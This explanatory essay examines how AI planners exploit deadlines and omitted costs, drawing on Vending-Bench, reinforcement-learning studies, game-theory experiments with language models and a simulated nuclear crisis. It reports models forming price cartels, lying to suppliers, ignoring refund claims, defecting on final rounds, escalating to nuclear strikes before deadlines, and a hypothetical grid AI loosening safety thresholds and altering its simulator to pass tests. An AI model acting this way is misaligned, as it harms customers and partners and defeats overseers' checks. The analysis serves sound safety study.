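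A longer horizon can make an objective count some later costs without adding new terms. TigerClaw's score, for example, subtracts 10 for each friendly unit destroyed. If the simulation continued for a year after the battle and included an insurgency, ambushes that destroyed friendly units would lower the score. Civilian deaths would not lower it directly, but a planner might learn to avoid killing civilians if the simulator made such deaths lead to more ambushes. An omitted cost can influence a plan this way only to the extent that it causes something the objective counts. The planner would have no such reason to avoid killing civilians in a population too weak or frightened to resist.

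### An AI agent scored on its bank balance

Andon Labs' benchmark *Vending-Bench 2* offers a way to test both kinds of cost with current language models, though in business rather than war. A model gets 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and runs the business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with customers who demand refunds. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, not unrealized profits.

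Unsold stock is a deferred item under this rule. A crate of soft drinks in storage on the last evening adds nothing to the score, although it would have earned money if customers had bought the drinks a week earlier. The first version of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), scored each model on its net worth and included unsold products at their wholesale price, which is a simple terminal value.

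The choice between the two rules can reverse a ranking. In the original experiments, the two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, had five runs each. Only one of these ten runs ended with more than its initial 500 dollars in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. The best run under the old rule would therefore have shown no profit under the new one. Counting the stock isn't obviously fairer, since Backlund and Petersson see that run's stockpile as partly a sign of bad management. The model kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from storage.

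A customer who pays for a faulty item and never gets a refund loses money, but the model's bank balance does not include that loss. Even after ten years, the balance would not reflect it unless the customer stopped buying.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $11,182. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since passed it with $15,515, according to Andon Labs' leaderboard. The clearest evidence about Opus 5's conduct comes from the Arena, a competitive version in which several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

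TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) relays more of the company's findings. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rival models, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Over six Arena games it paid its customers 8.54 dollars in refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol paid 655 dollars and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. The models could also report problems to a simulated management, but every report produced the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. (TechRepublic attaches the record balance to the Arena as well, but it belongs to the solo test.)

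Opus 5 paid only 8.54 dollars in refunds over six simulated years, so it must have refused or ignored nearly all claims from the start. A model that paid refunds normally for eleven months and then stopped would have paid far more. This suggests that the approaching end of the year did not cause the behavior. If it had, the behavior should have become worse in the final weeks, when customers, suppliers and rivals had little time left to respond.

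The dated examples from newer models fit this reading. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier about prices on day 6 of one run and day 200 of another, and Grok 4.7 did so on day 303. Three examples can't establish a rate, and we can't tell from the number of broken truces when Opus 5 broke them. But a supplier deceived on day 6 could still find out and retaliate during almost the whole year.

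The ignored refunds are therefore evidence of an omitted cost rather than an end effect. The model would have the same incentive to ignore them if the simulation ran for ten years, but charging it for each valid claim it refuses would change that incentive.

The test is weaker evidence about whether models exploit a deadline when they could gain from it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Even GPT-6 Astra averages only a quarter of that. Models that miss so much ordinary profit may also miss whatever profit the final weeks offer.

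### Knowing about the aftermath

One might object that an advanced AI system would understand war well enough to know that the peace matters, and would surely work out that a general who asks for a quick victory doesn't want a ruined country.

The objection fails for a search program or a policy trained on combat rewards. Such a system uses its knowledge to predict outcomes and its objective to rank them. Even with a perfect forecast of both aftermaths, it would still score plan A at 40 and plan B at 70, and pick A.

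The objection is stronger for language models, which can respond to what a request means as well as to what it literally specifies. The evidence from Vending-Bench is mixed. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements anyway. Andon Labs found that its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times under the same kind of score and rejected it every time, but still refused refunds. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers and earned more than any other model on the leaderboard.

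A score that omits a cost permits bad conduct but doesn't make it inevitable. How a language model behaves under such a score depends largely on its earlier training. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models misbehave if their training environments rewarded it, and then find ways to justify the behavior to themselves. Training can also improve conduct, though not always steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models, and found no deceptive or power-seeking conduct. Claude Fable 5, released soon afterward, behaved worse. A military staff that relies on a model to consider the aftermath of combat unprompted is therefore relying on dispositions that can change between versions.

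Even a model with good dispositions may not choose the plan. In IFPV, language models draft the plans and a simulator scores them. A model asked by a military staff to draft ten plans for ending a war might spare the power grid in nine of them because of what a blackout does to hospitals. If the staff then ranks all ten by how quickly the fighting ends, the one plan that attacks the grid may well rank first.

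## What a planner does as the end approaches

A planner that acts day by day can behave differently in the last week of a task than in the first, even if only the date has changed. With less time left, fewer consequences of each action fall inside the horizon, so an action that was bad on day 5 can be good on day 29. This happens even when no opponent anticipates the deadline. If the planner can also influence when the task ends, it may hasten the end, delay it, or bring about something that only looks like the end.

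### Last-moment grabs

Pardo and colleagues built a very small example, which they call the Last Moment problem. In state A the planner can stay, which earns nothing, or jump to state B, which earns 1 point. State B is a trap that the planner can't leave, and it loses 1 point at every later step. With $k$ steps left, jumping at once earns a total of

$$1 - (k-1) = 2 - k$$

Jumping earns −8 with ten steps left, 0 with two, and +1 with one. The best policy is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. The trap is as bad as before, but all of its penalties now fall after the episode ends. If scoring continued for ten more steps, the same jump would earn −9.

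A planner can do this only if it knows the time. Without a clock, every step in state A looks the same, and the best available policy is never to jump. Hiding the date from a military planner may not be a reliable safeguard, though. Pardo and colleagues point out that other observations can reveal the time, such as how far a robot has traveled. In a war, the planner could infer it from a shrinking enemy force or a nearly empty ammunition depot.

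The same behavior appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. When runs lasted 300 steps and the planner knew the time remaining, the robot learned to hop efficiently and then dive forward just before the limit. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". A fall would normally end the episode, but the run reaches its time limit before the robot falls. The dive is useless for a robot that has to keep walking, though it would make sense in a race.

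In an army, the same incentive produces the end effect familiar from economic plans. If trucks start to break down ten days after their crews stop maintaining them, and the planner expects the fighting to end on day 30, maintenance from day 21 onward adds nothing to the planner's objective. The trucks then fail in the first weeks of peace, when the army may need them to deliver food.

An approaching end can also make a planner stop acting. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a planner has three moves to reach one of two squares on a grid, worth 50 and 20 points, and loses 1 point per move. A planner that is given the remaining time heads for the closer square if it can reach it, and otherwise stands still, because an unfinished trip earns nothing. A campaign planner whose objective ends at the ceasefire would likewise have no reason to start clearing mines from a road that would open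 a week later.

### Rising risk

Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars task shows how a deadline changes the price of an accident. A car sits in slow traffic, nine slots from an exit, and earns 1 point if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with a probability of 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80%, but has a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. If the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of cases, the chances of success from one slot away are as follows, assuming the planner makes the best choice at every later step:

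| Steps left | Stay in the queue now | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% |

With one step left, a car scores 0 whether it crashes or fails to move, so crashing is no worse than waiting. With two steps left, waiting is slightly better, because a crash also removes a good chance of arriving on the next step. A car further back has to start taking risks sooner. From two slots away, overtaking is better with three steps left but not with four.

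A car that never overtakes is certain to reach the exit from the starting position if it has unlimited time. With only nine steps, it succeeds about 0.2% of the time, while a car that overtakes at every step succeeds 13% of the time. In the experiments, a planner given the time remaining learned to adjust its risk accordingly. Planners not given the time learned fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves that varied between training runs.

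A penalty for crashing helps only if it is large. With one step left and a penalty of $c$ points, overtaking is worth $0.8 - 0.1c$ and waiting is worth 0.5, so $c$ has to exceed 3, three times the reward for arriving. Similarly, a planner that earns a point only for taking a port by day 30 gets zero for both a failed assault on day 29 and a careful advance that arrives on day 32, no matter how many soldiers die in the assault.

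McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, gave a more general result for timed games in which a planner collects points but only winning or losing matters. The policy most likely to win generally depends on the time left and the score so far, and it may differ from the one that maximizes expected points.

The reason is easiest to see if the final margin follows a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely outcomes vary. The chance of finishing ahead is then

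$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A planner on course to lose by 2 points has a 2% chance of winning if $\sigma$ is 1 and a 31% chance if $\sigma$ is 4. It should take the gamble even if this worsens the expected margin to −3, since it would still have a 23% chance. For a planner on course to win by 2 points, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 4 cuts the chance from 98% to 69%, so it should play safe.

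Deadlines therefore make only some planners reckless. The danger is greatest when a campaign is behind schedule and the objective rewards only success by the deadline. A planner that loses points for each casualty, and has no separate bonus for winning, would gamble only if that improved the average result.

### Pushing trouble past the edge

A search program that looks only a fixed number of moves ahead has an artificial deadline. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the resulting mistakes the horizon effect. Chess programs of the time searched to a depth limit and then estimated the value of the positions they reached, mostly by counting pieces.

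The best-known case comes from a later version of the work, Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*. It is White's turn, and Black's pawns are closing in on a white bishop at the edge of the board. As ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* remarks, any human player can see at once that the bishop is lost. The program looks three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately:

1. It considers retreating the bishop. Black advances a pawn that shuts the bishop in, and the program correctly counts the bishop as lost.
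2. It looks for something better and considers advancing a pawn to threaten Black's knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop, which uses up the three moves.
3. Black's trapping move would now be the fourth. The program checks captures beyond its limit, but the trapping move is an ordinary pawn advance, so it rates the bishop as safe and concludes that it has saved a bishop for the price of a pawn.

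After the exchange, the bishop is still in danger. The program then looks for another delay, and Berliner expected it to give up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The Hopper robot's dive earns the highest return its objective allows, but the chess program lowers its own score, because the game continues beyond the search limit and the program's next search finds the problem it had just pushed past that limit.

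A military planner that searches 30 days ahead and runs again every week could make the same mistake. Suppose a surrounded garrison will surrender in 28 days, which costs 20 points. A supply convoy costs 3 points and delays the surrender by a week, to day 35. The planner sends the convoy, because 3 is less than 20 and day 35 is outside the search. A week later the surrender is 28 days away again, so it sends another. After seven convoys it has spent 21 points, and it still loses the garrison when the convoys run out. (If a relief force might arrive, buying time could be worth the price. The mistake lies in treating a delay as a rescue.)

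The chess program detects its mistake when it searches again on the next move. But if a planner's objective stops at a ceasefire, delaying a loss until after that date actually raises the score, and no later calculation counts the loss.

Looking further ahead helps less than one might expect. Some programmers extended the most promising line by two moves to check that it still looked good. Berliner found that this exposes threats that take one move to carry out, but not longer ones, and concluded that moving the horizon would not cure the problem. How a program should handle threats still unresolved at its limit is a matter of how it values the positions there.

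Berliner also described the opposite mistake, taking a gain too early because a better one lies beyond the search limit. In one position, White has a pawn close to promotion. Pushing it immediately forces Black to give up a knight for it, and a three-move search finds this gain. Two preparatory bishop moves would ensure that the pawn becomes a queen, which is worth far more, but the search doesn't reach that far. A campaign planner might similarly storm a port on day 29 and wreck its cranes, although the defenders would have handed it over intact on day 35.

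### Ending early and stalling

In the cases so far, someone else fixed the ending, but in many tasks the planner can choose when to end the episode. As with the simulated cars that crash, it gains by ending early only if the rewards it would miss are negative in total.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyzes an idealized planner that knows exactly how its environment works. The paper defines death as receiving no further input and shows that this is equivalent to entering a terminal state. It proves that if rewards are never negative, the planner avoids any action that means certain death, provided some other action has a positive value. It also proves that if rewards are always negative, the planner takes such an action whenever one is available.

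Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that a scale from 0 to 1 becomes a scale from −1 to 0, is enough to switch a planner from prolonging a task to ending it early. This would not affect which policy is best if the task could never end, but when it can end, the planner loses the extra point only for as long as the task continues.

A designer could easily make this change by accident. A planner that loses a point for each day of fighting scores higher when the war is shorter. But a planner that earns a point for each day its side holds the capital, until the ceasefire, can earn 60 points in a 60-day war and only 20 in a 20-day war.

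A time limit adds the option of doing nothing until it expires. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) works out when this pays for simulated pedestrians whose score is the energy they use. Walking to a goal at distance $d$ at the most efficient speed $v^*$ takes $d/v^*$ seconds and uses energy at twice the rate of standing still. Walking is therefore cheaper than standing until the time limit $T$ only if

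$$T > 2\frac{d}{v^*}$$

When the walk takes 40 seconds and the episode is limited to 60, the best policy is to stand still. A limit above 80 seconds would fix this, but longer episodes slow training, so the paper proposes an extra penalty for pedestrians who haven't arrived by the end.

Experimenters have observed both kinds of behavior. In *Learning to Bluff* (2007), a poker program that was losing chips early in training learned to stop playing and keep its remaining chips, which the paper calls "cowardice". It never improved that way, so the designers had to force it to play until it had learned something. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes programs that learned to get killed on purpose in the video game Road Runner. Dying at a precise moment on the first level sends the player back to repeat part of it, and the programs scored more points there than on the unfamiliar second level.

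A planner's estimate of how close the end is can matter as much as the reward. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a program for the board game Stratego kept moving a piece back and forth to threaten an opponent, and some games ended in draws that it could have won. Stratego declares a draw after a long period without an attack, and the program received a number $r$ that rose from 0 to 1 as this point approached. The designers limited the repeated threats and also replaced $r$ with

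$$r' = 1 - (1-r)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, a game halfway to a draw counts as three quarters of the way there. This made the program attack more readily without any retraining.

### Two reward tables from simulated combat

Designers of combat simulations have to decide how bad it is to run out of time compared with being defeated. AGAMOTTO, the West Point prototype, and Two-Bridge, a research benchmark built in StarCraft II, chose opposite orders:

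| How the episode ends | AGAMOTTO | Two-Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy force destroyed | +5 | +10 |
| Own force destroyed | −5 | −10 |
| Time runs out | 0 | −15 |

*Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner five soldiers on a map split by a cliff, with two bridges across it. The planner has five minutes of game time to win, either by destroying the enemy or by reaching a beacon, which earns 25 points.

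Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in defeat. Going by the ending rewards alone, AGAMOTTO's squad should attack only if $5p - 5(1-p) > 0$, or $p > 1/2$. If defeat is more likely than victory, it does better to avoid the enemy until time runs out. In Two-Bridge, if the beacon is out of reach, attacking is better whenever $10p - 10(1-p) > -15$. This holds even when $p$ is zero, so the soldiers should attack before time runs out even if they are certain to lose.

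These incentives follow from the point values, but neither paper establishes that a planner acted on them. In AGAMOTTO's baseline run, the squad averaged no enemy kills and no friendly losses per episode. Stalling would produce that result, but Corbett never describes it as stalling. The average reward of 7.75 also fits a squad that was still walking when time ran out. If 4,200 of its 5,000 decisions moved it closer to the enemy and 800 moved it away, it would earn 7.76 points from movement alone. Corbett also mentions a small penalty at every step in the text, which would make stalling less attractive, but the published table doesn't list one.

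In Two-Bridge, most failures were time-outs rather than charges that lost. Panda and colleagues trained three learning algorithms on nine versions of the map and tested each combination in 96 episodes. They describe the policies as indecisive, and combat victories were rare even when the planner's soldiers outnumbered the enemy. Earlier pilot runs included both idling and reckless attacks, but the researchers consider those runs unreliable because a flaw revealed where the enemy was.

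Other parts of the Two-Bridge reward may explain why the planners didn't charge. The planner also loses 0.05 points for each health point its soldiers lose. Soldiers in the standard game have 45 health points each, so losing all five would subtract another 11.25 points and bring the score for a fruitless charge to −21.25, which is worse than a time-out. Two of the three algorithms used a version of the reward in which damage to the enemy earns points at the same rate and each kill earns 1 point. Killing two enemy soldiers then earns 6.5 points, so a losing charge by soldiers already close to the enemy scores slightly better than a time-out.

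The time-out penalty was also far away for most of the episode. All three algorithms used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a 15-point penalty 600 steps ahead to about 0.04 points. By the time the penalty had much weight, the soldiers may have been too far from the beacon or the enemy to avoid it.

### When the reward comes from examples

A designer who doesn't trust a hand-written table can have the planner learn from an expert's behavior instead. In adversarial imitation learning, a second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert rather than the planner. The planner earns reward for actions that pass as the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that the reward formula in common versions of this method has a built-in bias about endings.

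One common reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, while the terminal state still yields zero. Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect in a task with three states, where the expert moves from the first to the second and then to the goal. The reward is about 0.30 for the expert's first move, about 0.48 for the last, and almost nothing for moving back from the second state to the first, because the expert never does that. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route scores 0.77 and a route with one detour scores 1.06, so the planner scores higher by going around in circles than by copying the expert.

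Kostrikov and colleagues gave the Hopper robot a discriminator that had learned nothing and rated every action at 0.5. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score because it earned reward for every step it stayed upright. The same reward formula failed completely on a robot arm that had to touch a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

When a formula gives negative rewards, the planner does the opposite and ends the episode as soon as possible to stop losing points. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias. It can occur even when the formula allows both positive and negative rewards. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the untrained planner's actions, so most rewards are negative and the planner often learns to end the episode before it learns to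 imitate.

Kostrikov and colleagues also learn a reward for the terminal state from the demonstrations, so that ending an episode is attractive only if the expert's episodes ended that way. According to the 2020 paper, this doesn't handle tasks with several terminal states, only some of which mean success. Combat is such a task, since it can end in a settlement, a surrender, a withdrawal or a defeat.

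This matters for AGAMOTTO because Corbett proposes imitation learning as a possible next step, with the squad leader's plan as the expert example. The paper gives the reward as $-\log(1-D)$, the version that is never negative. This reward could give the squad a new reason to prolong the attack unless the program also learns a value for the ending. Corbett has not tested the proposal and favors a different method, which would learn from both the leader's plan and the mission's reward table.

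Developers can check for these biases with small diagnostic tasks. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair in which the planner can either end the episode early or move between two states until time runs out. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward ending early does well in the −1 task and badly in the +1 task, and an algorithm biased toward carrying on does the reverse.

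### Satisfying the ceasefire indicator

A simulator records whether combat has ended, but in a real campaign someone has to infer it from an indicator, such as three days without a reported attack. If a planner loses a point for each day until the indicator switches, anything that switches it sooner improves the planner's score.

Suppose a planner loses one point per day until the episode ends, which happens after three days without fighting. One plan defeats and disarms the enemy in 40 days, and another scatters the enemy's fighters into the hills in 20. The plans score −43 and −23, so the planner chooses to scatter the enemy. The fighters regroup two months later and fight for another 60 days. The planner may have predicted this, but the later fighting doesn't lower the plan's score because the episode ended on day 23.

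In that case the indicator was correct, because the fighting had stopped for a while. The planner could also switch the indicator while the fighting continued. For example, if reports of attacks come from patrols, canceling the patrols reduces the number of reports.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar failure in a hypothetical AI system that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The system loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so the software still passes. The paper compares this to reports of real coding agents that modified the tests used to grade them.

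Requiring a longer quiet period solves the problem of the scattered enemy only if the period is longer than the enemy's absence. A 30-day period changes the scores to −70 and −50 but leaves the ranking the same. A 90-day period would still be running when the fighters return after two months, but the objective would then reward a plan that keeps them away for 91 days, for example by driving them across a border.

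## Known deadlines in contests with adversaries and partners

A lone planner takes more risks as a deadline approaches because fewer consequences still count. When an enemy or an ally knows the same date, the deadline can also undermine restraint long before it arrives. Much of the restraint between armies rests on fear of retaliation, but nobody has time to retaliate on the last day of fighting, and both sides can work this out in advance.

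### Working back from the last day

Suppose two armies decide every morning whether to spare or shell each other's power stations, and neither knows what the other has decided. The points follow the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard model of a situation in which each side gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does:

| | Enemy spares | Enemy shells |
|---|---|---|
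| We spare | 3 for us, 3 for the enemy | 0 for us, 5 for the enemy |
| We shell | 5 for us, 0 for the enemy | 1 for us, 1 for the enemy |

If the war lasts a single day, shelling is better whatever the enemy does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the enemy holds fire, and 1 instead of 0 if the enemy shells. Both sides therefore shell and get 1 point each.

A longer war gives them a reason to hold back, because an army that shells today can expect shells tomorrow. But suppose both know that the fighting will stop after day 10. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which starts at the end:

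1. On day 10 there is no tomorrow, so both sides shell.
2. On day 9 both sides know that the enemy will shell on day 10 whatever happens today. Sparing the power stations gains them nothing later, so both shell.
3. The same reasoning applies to day 8, and then to every earlier day back to the first.

Each side ends the war with 10 points, although mutual restraint would have earned it 30. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) states the result for a 15-round game with the same payoffs. If both players know which round is last, betrayal in every round is the only outcome in which each player's plan remains the best one at every point in the game.

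This argument requires each side to be sure that the other will follow it back to day 1. Suppose instead that the enemy might be playing tit-for-tat, sparing on the first day and then copying what we did the day before. Against such an enemy, shelling every day earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points and sparing every day earns 30. Sparing for nine days and shelling on the tenth earns 32, the most possible.

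If the enemy turns out to shell every day, we lose only 1 point by sparing on day 1 and shelling from then on. Trying restraint first could gain 18 points (32 instead of 14) or lose 1, so it raises our expected score if the chance of facing a tit-for-tat enemy is above 1 in 19, or about 5%. A planner that isn't sure about its opponent may therefore cooperate for most of a war and attack on the last day.

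### When nobody knows the last day

Now suppose that there is no fixed date, and that after each day the war continues with probability $\delta$. Both sides follow a rule called grim trigger: spare the power stations until the enemy shells once, then shell every day. If neither side ever breaks the truce, each can expect

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

A side that shells today gets 5 points now and 1 point on each later day that the war lasts:

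$$5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The first amount is at least as large as the second if

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

Restraint can therefore hold if the chance of another day is at least one half. A bigger payoff for betrayal raises this threshold. If shelling a peaceful enemy earned 7 points instead of 5, the threshold would be 4/6, or about 67%.

With $\delta = 0.9$ the war lasts ten days on average, as long as the war with the fixed date. Keeping the truce now earns an expected 30 points and breaking it on the first day earns 14, so restraint can survive in a war of the same expected length. (In these formulas the chance of continuing does the same work as a discount factor.)

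An uncertain end makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to shell every day, neither gains by being the only one to stop, however long the war may last. Restraint also requires that the war have no known last possible day. If the war could stop on any day but is certain to end by day 30, both sides will shell on day 30 if the war gets that far, and the backward induction can start from there.

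People respond to this difference, though less sharply than the theory predicts. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, reprint results from a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, who compared fixed and random endings with the same expected length:

| Expected rounds | Cooperation with a fixed end | Cooperation with a random end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 27.4% |
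| 4 | 21.4% | 37.6% |

The payoffs in this experiment were 65 for mutual cooperation, 35 for mutual betrayal and 100 for betraying a cooperator, so the threshold for $\delta$ was (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54. The randomly ending game that averaged two rounds had a $\delta$ of 0.5, slightly too low for grim trigger to work, but people still cooperated nearly three times as often as with two fixed rounds. With four fixed rounds, people cooperated about a fifth of the time, although the theory predicts they never would.

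Zheng and colleagues ran the same experiment on six language models from 2024 and early 2025. The models also cooperated more when another round was possible, but across the study's games they adapted less than people did to changes in the situation.

### Language models in ten-round games

The largest test of how language models treat a known last round comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It covers 25 models from seven developers and includes 7,668 ten-round sequences from games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. Four of these games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the others include sharing a common resource and splitting a restaurant bill. The prompt stated the number of rounds and listed all earlier moves, and neutral letters stood in for "cooperate" and "defect". Affonso publishes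 round-by-round cooperation rates for a selection of models, including these:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds and in none in the tenth. In their written reasoning, Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then used words such as "strategic" and "defect". People in similar experiments still cooperate about 10% to 20% of the time in the final round.

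This is close to the 32-point plan from the example, not full backward induction, which would have had Gemini 3 Pro defecting from round 1. The experiment favored that plan because of the opponents it used. To limit costs, Affonso tested the nine most capable models only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Against a program that rewards cooperation and can't anticipate the end, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The experiment doesn't show how two such models would treat each other when both can anticipate the end.

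Claude Opus 4.6 showed no last-round effect. It cooperated only 57% of the time in round 10, but probably more because of its opponents than because of the deadline, since some of the programs defect often or always. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and less than 5% of the time after an opponent defected.

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round. But the experiment can't rule out that they just don't apply backward induction to these games. A military staff would want to know which explanation is right, because a model that values keeping a truce might still keep it in its next version, but one that merely overlooked an opportunity to gain by breaking it might not.

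GPT-5 Nano defected in every round, as backward induction prescribes, but perhaps without using backward induction. Affonso describes the model as treating each round as a separate decision to defect. That reasoning is correct in a one-day war, but defecting in all ten rounds against a tit-for-tat opponent earns only 14 of the 32 points available.

Older and smaller models may not react to the last round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, a player gets 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 and brings the group 1.6. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in Teo's human comparison data, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

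The 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount in nearly every setting, even when the prompt identified the final round. However, the version trained to follow instructions contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described an uncertain end instead of a fixed one. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation but didn't infer what a particular last round implies.

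Google's larger models do work it out. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two Gemini Pro agents play rival firms that choose how much to produce. The price falls as their total output rises. If each firm considers only its own profit, both produce 5 units and earn 25 each. If both cut production to 3.75 units, they earn about 28 each.

The agents reached 3.75 by round 5 without communicating. In round 9 one of them moved up to 4.5, and in the last round an agent played the exact selfish response. Yao and colleagues report that the agents explicitly used backward induction in their reasoning. In their mathematical model, cooperation fades in proportion to the rounds remaining, but the published example looks more like a sudden drop near the end.

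Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested games without a known deadline. Seven models played a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the table of the two armies, and could send each other messages. Each game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. Cooperation was about 95% in the first two rounds and still about 90% in rounds 11 to 15.

That fits the theory, but it's weak evidence that hiding the end made the difference, because no group of models was told there would be 15 rounds. Some of these models might have cooperated to the end anyway, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

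Cooperation appeared to decline to 76% in the raw records of this experiment. One model, Kimi K2, used up its token allowance before answering on 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. The decline largely disappeared when Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the empty answers. Anyone who finds a model turning hostile late in a game should first check that the model made those moves.

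### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides evidence about deadlines and war from simulated crises in which language models lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves.

On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models picked from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a hidden number between −95 and 1000:

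| Level | Action |
|---|---|
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 175 | Tactical nuclear weapons moved forward |
| 450 | First use of a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Multiple tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers |

The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. In nine games, the only deadline the models knew of was a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won.

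GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two conditions. The median of its highest level per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Its results reversed too (the table leaves out games between copies of the same model):

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
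| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions, so the deadline changed its results much more than its own level of escalation.

Opponents tended to expect GPT-5.2 to keep behaving as it had. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threats as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won by knockout. In a 20-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On turn 19 it chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which it said would "force a halt before Turn 20". Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built this reputation deliberately.

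The rules also made late escalation attractive. It won territory, and on the last turn the opponent had no chance to respond. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but those losses didn't matter once the game ended. The score didn't include destroyed cities, fallout or anything else that happened after the last turn.

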